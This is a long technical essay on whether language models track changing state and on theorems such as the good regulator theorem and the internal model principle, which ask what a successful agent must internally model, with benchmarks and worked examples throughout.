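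The room-swap documents test only swaps. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, compares swaps with easier assignments. Its developers start with a sequence that mixes swaps and fresh values, then make easier versions by replacing the swaps with additions or fresh values, or by having every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. The variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect the kind of update. Sequences have 8 to 64,000 assignments and come in six formats, such as computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms.

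The developers had Olmo 3 and its hybrid version choose among five final states, apparently without writing any steps. Both did well on constants and got about 90% right on fresh values. On swaps, they did no better than chance at any length, even in each model's best format.

This is again weak evidence for a depth limit. Tracking eight assignments should not take more layers than either model has, and the hybrid's recurrent layers have the negative eigenvalues needed for swaps. Both models also did much better when the assignments appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in an essay than when the same assignments appeared as spreadsheet instructions, which suggests that they did not have a general procedure.

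Four frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write the final state themselves. They did well on constants and fresh values, but on additions and swaps they fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The developers do not state how much the models could write before answering. Lee ran three of these models on other items from the benchmark, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and found that the limit could greatly affect the results. On 30 addition problems with 32,000-token inputs, Opus finished 17 and got them all right, but ran into the limit on the other 13.

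GPT-6 Sol usually finished within the token limit but still failed. It solved 1 of 30 addition problems and none of 30 swap problems, though it hit the limit on only two of the addition problems and four of the swap problems. With the limit raised to 65,536 tokens and the reasoning effort raised to "high", it solved 4 addition problems and 1 swap problem. When it could write and run a program instead, it solved 25 and 27.

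The benchmark's developers prove that an idealised fixed-depth transformer can solve the addition problems at any length, because the additions wrap around at a fixed number. The TC0 limit therefore can't explain the failures on additions. It could contribute to failures on swaps, but only if the model doesn't write enough steps. Lee warns that a bound on arbitrarily long inputs doesn't identify the cause of errors at a particular length.

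The harder updates also seem relevant to ordinary programming. StateBench measured the share of a program's steps at which altering a variable could change the final output. The share was typically about three quarters in its addition and swap sequences, compared with 8% in the easier ones. Short Python functions from an existing test of code understanding fell into two main groups, one with very high shares and one with very low.

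### Chess positions from lists of moves

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 human chess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the current board. They do not report whether the model could reason in writing before answering.

They scored each board by the moves it allows rather than by the share of squares that match, because a board missing only a king matches on more than 98% of squares but makes no sense as chess. They generated random four-move continuations from the model's board and checked what share were also legal on the real one. The average share was about 0.6 after 5 moves and 0.015 after 50. If each move in a continuation were equally likely to be legal, these figures would correspond to about 88% and 35% per move.

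A fixed-depth network can track games of this length. The six-layer transformer that Walker and Lyons trained on chess positions got almost every position exactly right in human games averaging 69 moves, without writing anything down. GPT-4o was trained differently and also had to write the board in a standard text format, where it could make mistakes even if it had tracked the pieces correctly.

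### Secrets that the model has not written down

In the chess and room-swap tests, the input determines the state, but when a model has to make up a secret, the input contains no record of it. Mozer and colleagues show a conversation in which a user asked Gemini 3, in its fast mode, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and reply only "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model replied "lower" to 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three replies.

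A language model cannot make a random choice and keep it only in its activations. Its weights and the text so far determine the activations, and the only random step is the software's choice of a token from the model's predicted probabilities. If a model is asked to think of a number and doesn't write it down, it has either not chosen one or has derived it from the text in a fixed way.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the visible conversation fits both "jazz" and "fuzzy", and the player asks whether the word contains an F. The right answer depends on which word the model chose. If the model sees only the conversation, its probability of answering yes is the same whichever word it chose, so it cannot always be right. This holds for a network of any depth. But the proof assumes the model could have chosen either word after the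 same opening. A model that always chose "jazz" could stay consistent by choosing it again at every turn.

Baldelli and colleagues played four rounds of Hangman with a model and then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the clues. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. They tested four models with 20 to 235 billion parameters, all of which could reason in writing before each reply.

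| What the model kept between turns | Consistent games |
|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% |
| All its private reasoning | 82–98% |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Commercial chat services generally discard the reasoning after each reply, so a model may choose a word in one turn and have no record of it in the next. Four memory systems designed to store and retrieve facts from conversations did not help and scored between 0% and 14%.

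Keeping the text was not always enough. In a second task, models played a patient with a secret illness, and scores ranged from 16% to 82% even when all the reasoning was kept. One of the models often gave the illness away. Mozer and colleagues also show Gemini 3 choosing 42 in its written reasoning, correctly replying "lower" to a guess of 60, and then replying "lower" to a guess of 42. They say the number was still in the model's input. If so, the model failed to use information it had.

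### A meaning that arrives too late

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) reports a failure that does depend on the order of the layers. In the experiment with the ambiguous "bank", Gemma-2-9B answered yes or no directly, without written steps. The prompt contained a clue, such as a fishing rod, and up to five unrelated sentences. The model got credit only if it correctly answered both whether the bank was a geographical feature and whether it was a financial institution.

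The unrelated sentences sharply reduced accuracy and made "bank" take on the right meaning at a later layer. By about layer 20, roughly halfway through the network, the researchers could already tell from the last token whether the model was going to say yes or no. Cutting off attention to the clue in the first half of the network reduced accuracy, but cutting it off in the second half had no effect. If "bank" takes on its meaning after the halfway point, the model cannot use that meaning in its answer.

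To test this, the researchers copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, and accuracy rose. The copied vector might have helped only because it went through some layers twice, so they also held it fixed until it reached the layer it came from. The gain was about the same. They tried many pairs of layers and counted a case as solved if any pair worked, which makes the gain look larger than a practical fix would achieve. But a similar search using random noise helped only slightly.

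This is better evidence about the cause than an error rate, because the researchers changed when the information became available and kept the question the same. Mozer and colleagues note that newer and more powerful models make this mistake much less often.

### No world model, or one rebuilt each time?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes failures like these as evidence that language models have no robust model of the world. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. A traditional chess program has one, because it stores the board and updates it after each move. ChatGPT could explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing, also made illegal moves, in one test after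 only four moves. Marcus concludes that language models imitate familiar openings and get lost once memory no longer helps. He makes the same case in *LLMs are not like you and me*.

Part of Marcus's argument was already out of date when he made it in mid-2025. He wrote that he knew of no solid evidence for an internal world model in anything more complicated than Othello, but Karvonen had by then read and edited the board state inside networks trained only on the text of chess games. The illegal moves show that ChatGPT and o3 did not reliably use a correct board, but they do not show that training on text cannot produce one.

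*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether strange mistakes show that a language model lacks a world model. It argues that people don't have a clean world model either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well.

One can also object to the requirement that the representation persist. A transformer has access to the whole conversation and, as Mozer and colleagues point out, often computes what is relevant only when it is needed. It could rebuild the board from the past moves each time it generates a new one. A network that did this correctly would have a faithful model of the game without storing a board between moves.

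This reply works only when the text contains enough information. Rereading the conversation cannot recover a Hangman word that the model chose in deleted reasoning, but it would have been enough in the number game. After replying "lower" to 60 and 41, the model could have worked out that the number was between 1 and 40 and replied "lower" to 70, even if it had never chosen a number. So even if language models rebuild the state instead of storing it, they sometimes rebuild it wrongly.

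The results on written reasoning are harder to reconcile with Marcus's view that everything these models do is mimicry. Three models solved all five documents, even though there are far too many possible sequences of 1,000 room swaps for memorised examples to help. Qwen3.8-27B must also have some general rule for combining rearrangements, since it applied one correctly 32 times in a row when it could write, although it could hardly ever combine two rearrangements without visible reasoning.

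## What do the good regulator and internal model theorems say an agent must contain?

Marcus argues from a language model's failures that it has no world model. Several theorems from cybernetics, control theory and reinforcement learning support the opposite kind of inference, from an agent's success to the presence of a model. They use different definitions of success and of a model, and one of these definitions is so broad that a doorstop meets it.

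### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems is from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A system is in one of several states s, each with a fixed probability. A regulator chooses an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). At an airport, for example, the state might consist of the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and the regulator would be the control tower. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

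H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z).

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. Conant and Ashby chose it because it also works for outcomes that people can only sort into categories, such as the species of fish in a net. But it doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. A heating system that always brought a room to exactly 50 degrees would have an entropy of zero, even though the room would be uncomfortable.

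Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy chooses its action as a function of the state, r = h(s). They call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

To see why, suppose half of all days are cold. On cold days a regulator tosses a coin to choose between two heater settings, one that brings the room to 20 degrees and one that brings it to 21. On other days the room always reaches 20. The outcome is then 20 degrees three quarters of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the first setting on cold days, the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is more common overall, so an optimal regulator never does this. It may still mix actions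 that have the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy. Its action is then a function of the state.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models in this sense, and call them "unnecessarily complex". They still conclude that the brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, must model its environment.

### Why critics find it weak

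*Every Good Regulator* has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but critics dispute whether it proves what its title claims. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only some good regulators.

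Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof in the 1970 paper gives the regulator the system's state, while the paper's introduction describes a regulator that receives information about whatever is disturbing the system. A regulator that already has the state does not have to infer anything, so it is unsurprising that its actions are a function of the state. Even a regulator that copied the state to its output would count as a model.

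The function h can also be constant. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, note that a regulator which takes the same action in every state would satisfy the definition. If a room is so well insulated that the weather doesn't affect it, the best heater setting is the same every day. A regulator that always uses this setting counts as a model of the weather under the definition, although it contains no information about the weather.

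Wentworth shows that the theorem becomes less trivial if the regulator receives some other input x, from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator must then take the same action for any two inputs that imply the same state. If the input leaves the state uncertain and the aim is to maximise expected utility, the best action depends on the input only through the belief state it leads to, P(S | x). (Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later took up the case of noisy outcomes and a regulator that doesn't see the state.)

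These versions still concern only the regulator's behaviour. It must act as if it worked out the state before choosing an action, but it need not actually work out the state. In the shell game, a lookup table that paired every list of swaps with the ball's final position would pass the test without representing where the ball was after any intermediate swap.

### When the task comes after the evidence

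Wentworth's main repair makes the regulator store information. Suppose someone watches the cups, but one of the swaps happens behind a cloth. Given what the watcher saw, the ball is in position 3 with probability 0.6 and position 5 with probability 0.4. The watcher writes a note, forgets everything else, and only then learns the task.

If the task is always to point to the ball, the note only has to contain "3", and it would be the same if the probability of position 3 were 0.9. But suppose the task is to accept or refuse a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is in position 3. At a price of $0.75, a watcher who believes 0.6 should refuse and one who believes 0.9 should accept, so the two beliefs require different notes. If tickets can be offered for every position and at every price, any two different beliefs lead to different choices for at least one ticket, so the note must determine all the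 probabilities exactly.

In the general version, the regulator first sees evidence X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the task, and chooses its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

- The regulator's choices maximise expected utility.
- The evidence arrives before the task.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without making worse choices.
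- For any two different belief states, there is some task Y for which the best choices differ.

Under these conditions, M corresponds one-to-one to the belief state P(S | X). When two pieces of evidence lead to the same belief state, the best choice in any given task is the same for both, so a regulator that stores as little as possible gives them the same summary. It must give them different summaries when their belief states differ, because some task then requires different choices.

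This result is much stronger than the original because it concerns what the regulator stores between two moments, rather than just how it acts. But it depends heavily on its conditions. Without the limit on storage, the watcher could copy out the full list of observed swaps and still choose correctly for every ticket. If ticket prices were always multiples of ten cents, rounded probabilities would be enough. The theorem also doesn't specify how the information is encoded, so the note could be in a cipher that a simple probe could not read.

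The regulator must store a belief about the state, and this belief covers the rules of change only if S includes them. For example, if the watcher suspected that the dealer sometimes palms the ball, and some tickets depended on this, the note would also have to give the probability of cheating.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought it primitive for a regulator to wait for an error and then correct it. A cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but its skin usually senses cold air first, so the cow can respond before its blood temperature drops. But many engineered controllers work by correcting errors. For these, control theorists have a more concrete result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976.

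The linear form of the internal model principle applies to a controller that must remove the error in the long run for every disturbance of a given kind, even if the controlled system differs slightly from its design. Such a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room d degrees below its target, and a heater at setting u warms the room by gu degrees. The error at step t is

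e_t = d − g u_t.

An *integrator* is a controller that adds up past errors:

u_{t+1} = u_t + k e_t.

Substituting this into the first equation gives e_{t+1} = (1 − gk) e_t, so the error shrinks by the same factor at each step as long as gk is between 0 and 2. With d = 8, g = 1 and k = ½, the errors are 8, 4, 2, 1, …, approaching 0, and the heater settings are 0, 4, 6, 7, …, approaching 8.

A controller that responds only to the latest error, with u_{t+1} = k e_t, does worse. Its errors are 8, 4, 6, 5, 5½ and so on, and settle at 5⅓. They can't settle at zero, because with no error this controller would switch off the heater and the room would get cold again.

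The same point explains why a model is necessary. Once the error stays at zero, the controller has no error to react to but must still keep the heater at 8, so its setting must persist without any input. When e_t = 0, the integrator follows the rule u_{t+1} = u_t, which matches the weather's rule, d_{t+1} = d_t. If the disturbance rose and fell in a regular cycle, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

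The controller could do without the integrator by measuring the weather directly and setting the heater to d/g. But if the heater were 10% weaker than specified, the room would stay 0.8 degrees too cold, while the integrator would still bring the error to zero. That is why the principle requires the controller to work even when the system differs from its design.

The integrator therefore contains the rule of change "the disturbance stays constant", and its setting converges to a value that reflects the current disturbance. It does not contain a model of the room or the heater, and it doesn't need the value of g. The principle requires a model only of what the controller has to cancel.

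### Goals with many steps

An integrator has a single goal. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that even intelligent behaviour in general does not need explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent does need them if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a). These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a model as an estimate of these transition probabilities. The model therefore describes how the environment changes, not its current state, which the agent already sees.

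The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals in any sequence. The agent's regret is bounded by δ if, for every goal of depth at most n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy succeeds).

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

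|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times. Pressing a button commits the robot to one option, and the robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the option more likely to succeed.

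For k = 6, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so an optimal robot presses red. For k = 7, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it presses green. The switch at 7 gives the estimate 7/10 = 0.7. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to the number of attempts times P. The researcher can make this estimate from the button the robot would press first for each k, without watching it push the door.

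Each push adds two sub-goals, returning to the door and getting a particular result. The button adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. For an optimal robot, the theorem limits the error to at most 0.145 with ten pushes and 0.0145 with a thousand.

We can also estimate the probabilities from a much worse agent if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the robot may choose an option that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the other. Its first switch from red to green could come anywhere from k = 5 to k = 9, giving an estimate between 0.5 and 0.9. But with a thousand pushes, this robot's error bound is 0.046.

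Rare events are an exception. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, an optimal robot facing ten pushes would always bet that it stays shut, so the estimate would be zero. An agent with short goals therefore doesn't have to know that such events are possible.

Agents whose goals all concern the next step are another exception. If a robot's only task is to open the door on the next try, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It would push whether the probabilities of success for pushing and pulling were 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals places no useful bound on any transition probability, so the policy is not enough to recover a model that could simulate the environment.

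Experiments tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem assumes good performance on every goal that its proof uses, but every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment.

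### Does the policy contain the model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that the policy and an accurate model contain equivalent information. They do not claim that the agent uses such a model to plan. Their method treats the agent as a black box, so the theorem doesn't show where in a network the probabilities are, or whether a researcher could find them with a probe.

It is debatable whether this kind of information counts as a model. A table giving the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and someone could extract the door's probability by comparing its entries. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who don't count a lookup table as a model, would presumably reject this one too. Richens and colleagues can reply that the same extraction method works for every competent agent and receives no examples of the true probabilities, so the information must come from the policy. This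 is a good answer to the suspicion that the researcher supplies the model, but it doesn't show that the agent has the probabilities in a form it could use for something else.

The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent knows the rules perfectly but plans badly, its choices may reveal little about them, while a probe of its activations might still detect that knowledge. Richens and colleagues also prove a variant for an agent with false beliefs. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same bets recover that model, even if it is wrong.

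### Shifts in the environment

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in their environment rather than in their goal. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues add in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that the theorem treats the agent as a mapping from a known shift to a policy, and that researchers can recover the causal model by querying this mapping. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to agents that make a series of decisions.

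An agent's response to a shift can reveal what it thinks causes what. For example, low barometer readings usually come before rain. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and is told that a prankster will set the barometer to "low" tomorrow. It will take the umbrella if it thinks low readings cause rain, and ignore the news if it understands that they don't. Varying the prankster's chance of success and noting where the agent changes its mind would also reveal how strong it thinks the effect is, much as the bets on the door reveal a probability.

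An agent that only has to reach new goals in a fixed environment may not need to know whether a low reading causes rain or rain causes a low reading. It can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, which describe how often the two occur together at the next step. If none of the agent's actions changes one without the other, these probabilities are consistent with either causal direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

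### Hidden domains and what memory must contain

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent knows which shift has happened, but Yamin and colleagues remove this information. Each episode starts in one of several *domains* with different rules, and the agent sees the ordinary state but not the domain. It chooses actions based only on the goal and its memory of what has happened so far.

The theorem concerns a state that is the same in two domains but requires different actions. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, and an agent has to reach the end of the upper arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" buttons work normally, and in the other they are swapped. At the fork the agent sees the same thing in both domains but has to press different buttons. If it presses the correct button in each domain, its memory must differ between them, since nothing else could make its actions differ.

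Yamin and colleagues turn this into a bound for agents that are only nearly optimal. The bound depends on five quantities:

- ε_opt is the largest amount by which the agent's expected discounted reward falls short of the best possible in any domain.
- ε_gap is the least that a wrong action at the fork costs.
- ρ is the least probability with which any sufficiently good policy reaches the fork at the relevant time.
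- γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
- t is the time at which the agent reaches the fork, which may differ between domains.

An agent that takes the wrong action at the fork with probability q loses at least ρ γ^t ε_gap q on average. It can't lose more than ε_opt, so q is at most

η = ε_opt / (ρ γ^t ε_gap).

In the first domain, the agent therefore takes an action that is right there with probability at least 1 − η₁. In the second domain those actions are all wrong, so it takes one of them with probability at most η₂. Its action depends on the domain only through its memory, so the distributions of its memory at the fork must differ at least as much as its actions do:

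TV(memory in domain 1, memory in domain 2) ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂.

TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the agent always reaches the fork after four steps, γ is 0.99, a wrong action loses 0.5 and the agent falls short by at most 0.05, then each η is about 0.104 and the distance is at least 0.79. If the agent falls short by 0.25, the bound is zero, because the agent could choose wrongly about half the time.

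Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in *ForkWorld*, a small gridworld with a fork of this kind. The goal could be at the end of either arm, and the controls were normal or swapped. They trained each type of agent eight times. Agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes. They would have succeeded in 50% by committing to either arm, but they often lingered at the fork or went back along the corridor. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and memoryless agents that were told the domain succeeded every time.

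The researchers then trained a linear probe to read the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, the probe's accuracy was 48% for every agent, no better than chance. On later visits, after the agents had tried an arm and come back, it was 97% to 100% for agents with memory and 50% for the agent without memory.

The theorem does not apply to an agent's first visit to the fork in ForkWorld. The corridor gives no clue to the domain, so the memory distributions at that point must be the same in both domains, and no agent can be close enough to optimal to meet the theorem's condition. The theorem does not apply to later visits either, because an agent that knew the domain would go straight to the correct end and never return to the fork. The probe results therefore illustrate the reasoning behind the theorem rather than test its bound. A version of ForkWorld that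 let the agent try the controls on the way to the fork would be a better test.

This theorem requires the memory to distinguish the domains, but not to contain their rules. An agent could satisfy it with a single bit that records whether the controls are swapped. Yamin and colleagues also prove a result about the rules. If someone can estimate from the memory how valuable each action is for a large enough set of one-step goals, they can also decode approximate probabilities for the next state. This assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of an action for a one-step goal is itself a prediction about the next state.

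In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common next state was wrong 46% of the time. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than this baseline.

### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues revisit the claim that every good regulator has a model, and prove it using a different meaning of "has", in which an outside observer may attribute beliefs to the regulator. Artificial life researchers have built many machines that do their jobs with no apparent model inside, and this definition accounts for them.

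In this setting, the agent and its environment both change deterministically, and the agent receives sensor readings that may not reveal the whole environment. The observer chooses a *good set* of pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set R that (x, y) never leaves once inside.

Take a thermostat whose heater is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it reaches 19. If it starts with the heater on at 19 degrees, it goes through these combinations for ever:

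on, 19 → on, 20 → off, 21 → off, 20 → on, 19.

These four combinations form the set R. The observer interprets each state of the thermostat as the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in R. The thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

The beliefs also update sensibly. If the agent correctly believes the temperature is "19 or 20" and the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. The reading would justify the more precise belief "21", but the definition allows an agent to forget information.

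Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. Most of the proof restates the condition that the pair never leaves R as the condition that each belief, updated on the latest action and sensor reading, is contained in the next belief.

Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of a trivial case. It has only one state, so its attributed belief about the door never changes. The theorem also covers the other extreme, such as a detective whose beliefs, and therefore next actions, change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model may not be worth taking seriously, and they leave a measure of how trivial a model is for later work.

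This makes the theorem very general, but it also means that attributing a model to an agent tells us only that the agent regulates successfully. The observer uses the real environment's rules to check that the beliefs are consistent, and the agent need not contain those rules. Observers can also choose different good sets or sets R, and so attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

The theorems therefore support quite different claims about what is inside an agent:

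| Theorem | Success required | Does the agent observe the state? | What the model represents | Where the model sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest outcome entropy, with no needless randomness | Yes | Current state, though the mapping may be constant | Choice of actions |
| Wentworth | Best choices on tasks revealed later, with the smallest possible store | Not necessarily | Beliefs about the state | Stored summary |
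| Francis and Wonham | No lasting error, even if the system differs slightly from its design | Only the error | Rules of the disturbance | Controller's own dynamics |
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret under many known shifts | It knows which shift has occurred | Causal rules | Mapping from shifts to policies |
| Richens and colleagues | Bounded regret on goals with several steps | Yes | Rules, as transition probabilities | Policy |
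| Yamin and colleagues, memory theorem | Near-optimal reward in every hidden domain | Yes, but not the domain | Which domain it is in, where this affects the right action | Memory |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying within the good set | Not necessarily | Possible current states | Observer's interpretation of the agent's states |

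## Do those theorems apply to agents built from fixed-depth networks?

None of these theorems depends on how many layers an agent's network has. They show what an agent must contain if it succeeds, so a depth limit matters only where it keeps the agent from succeeding. Whether it does so depends mainly on whether the agent can see the current state or has to work it out from a history of changes.

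### When the agent can see the state

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state at every step, as it would in a shell game with glass cups. To plan, the agent needs to know the rules for how the state changes, such as which swap would move the ball to position 3. But it never has to work out where the ball is from past swaps, because it can see the ball. A network can store the rules in its weights and apply them to the state it sees, however long the game has lasted.

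When a goal has several steps, the agent has to keep track of which steps it has completed, even when the environment is fully observable. If a robot has to visit the kitchen and then return to the hall, it can't tell from seeing the hall whether it has already been to the kitchen. It has to work this out from its history, which is a form of state tracking.

This is an easy form of state tracking, though. Progress through a sequence of sub-goals only moves forward, or ends in failure if a required event doesn't happen. It can't be undone, whereas cup swaps are hard to track partly because later swaps can undo earlier ones. In Krohn–Rhodes terms, tracking this progress takes memory units but no counters that wrap around. Liu and colleagues' result on solvable automata then implies that, for any fixed goal, some transformer can track progress with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the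 length of the history. This is an inference from that result, since Richens and colleagues don't discuss depth.

The goals used in the proof are easier still. The robot that bets on a sticky door has to push it ten times, so its progress depends only on how many times it has pushed and how many times the door has opened. One attention layer can count both, but the robot doesn't need the counts, because after pressing a button it should just keep returning to the door and pushing. The only difficulty is choosing the button, which it can do by comparing the cutoff in the bet with the probability it has learned that the door opens. A fixed-depth network can therefore meet the theorem's conditions on these goals, and the theorem then applies to it as it does to any other agent.

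One practical problem is that the goals can be too long for a network to read. Each goal lists its sequences of sub-goals one by one, so a bet on ten pushes contains all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and a bet on a hundred pushes would contain about 10^30. A shorter notation, such as "at most seven openings", would solve this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) offers another solution by proving a version of the theorem that needs only choices between two sequences.

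In that version, the agent chooses between a run of openings and a run of failures. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.7. Three openings in a row have probability 0.343 and a single failure has probability 0.3, so an optimal agent chooses the openings. Four openings in a row have probability 0.24, so it chooses the single failure. These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.682 and 0.724. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, compared with 1/√n in the original error bound.

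### When the state is hidden but the agent doesn't need it

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state. Cifuentes extends their theorem to this case, and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The depth limit might matter here, since an agent that can't see the whole state would seem to need to keep track of it.

The goals in the proof require no state tracking. A blindfolded robot could press the red or green button and then move at random. In a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, random movement will eventually bring the robot to the door and make it push, as many times as the bet requires. Each push opens the door with the same probability as before. Nothing the robot could observe would improve its chances, so the best policy can ignore observations after the first choice, and even a very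 shallow network could follow it.

The blindfolded robot can achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so, but to choose the right button, it must have learned how often the door opens. Its policy therefore contains the rules for how its environment changes but no estimate of the current state, so an agent can have a "world model" in one of these two senses without having one in the other.

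The result depends on how the goals are defined. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent that could observe nothing would need no model. Moving at random is optimal only because the goals have no time limit. If the robot had to finish quickly, it would need to know where it was, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might then be false.

We can also infer less from an agent's behaviour when its choices are random. A robot that always chooses between the two buttons with equal probability has at least half the best possible chance of success on every bet, yet its choices contain no information about the door. The theorem for random policies therefore requires δ, the permitted shortfall from the best policy, to be less than one half.

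### Having the information and computing the state

Yamin and colleagues proved that if two hidden domains require different actions at the same fork, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. But in their theorem, memory can be any function of the history, including an exact copy, which a transformer has if it keeps its whole input. Two histories that require different actions are different inputs, so the transformer's memories of them differ before the network computes anything.

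The theorem also puts no limit on the computation that turns memory into an action. In the shell game, the memory could be the list of swaps, and the network could work out where the ball is only when it has to point. Yamin and colleagues' result about decoding the rules from memory doesn't limit computation either, because it concerns only whether a suitable function exists, not whether a shallow network could compute it.

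The ForkWorld experiment shows that the memory may need little computation. Among the agents that had to infer the domain, the most successful had no recurrence, only a window containing the last three states and the actions taken. To tell whether the controls were swapped, an agent only had to find one moment in that window when it pressed "up" and check which way it moved.

Total variation distance, which the theorem uses to compare memories, can also count two memories as completely distinct when their vectors differ only in the last decimal place. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* uses a 2020 lemma by Hahn, which shows that in a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the output at the last position by at most order 1/n. After 1,000 events at a light switch, two histories that differ in a single flip can therefore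 lead to almost the same vector, although the light is on in one case and off in the other.

If the part of the agent that chooses actions responds smoothly to this vector, it will choose almost the same way in both cases. The paper proves, without relying on any conjecture about circuits, that such an agent cannot track the light switch at every length. The proof doesn't cover an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because a tiny difference in the vector can change which action that is.

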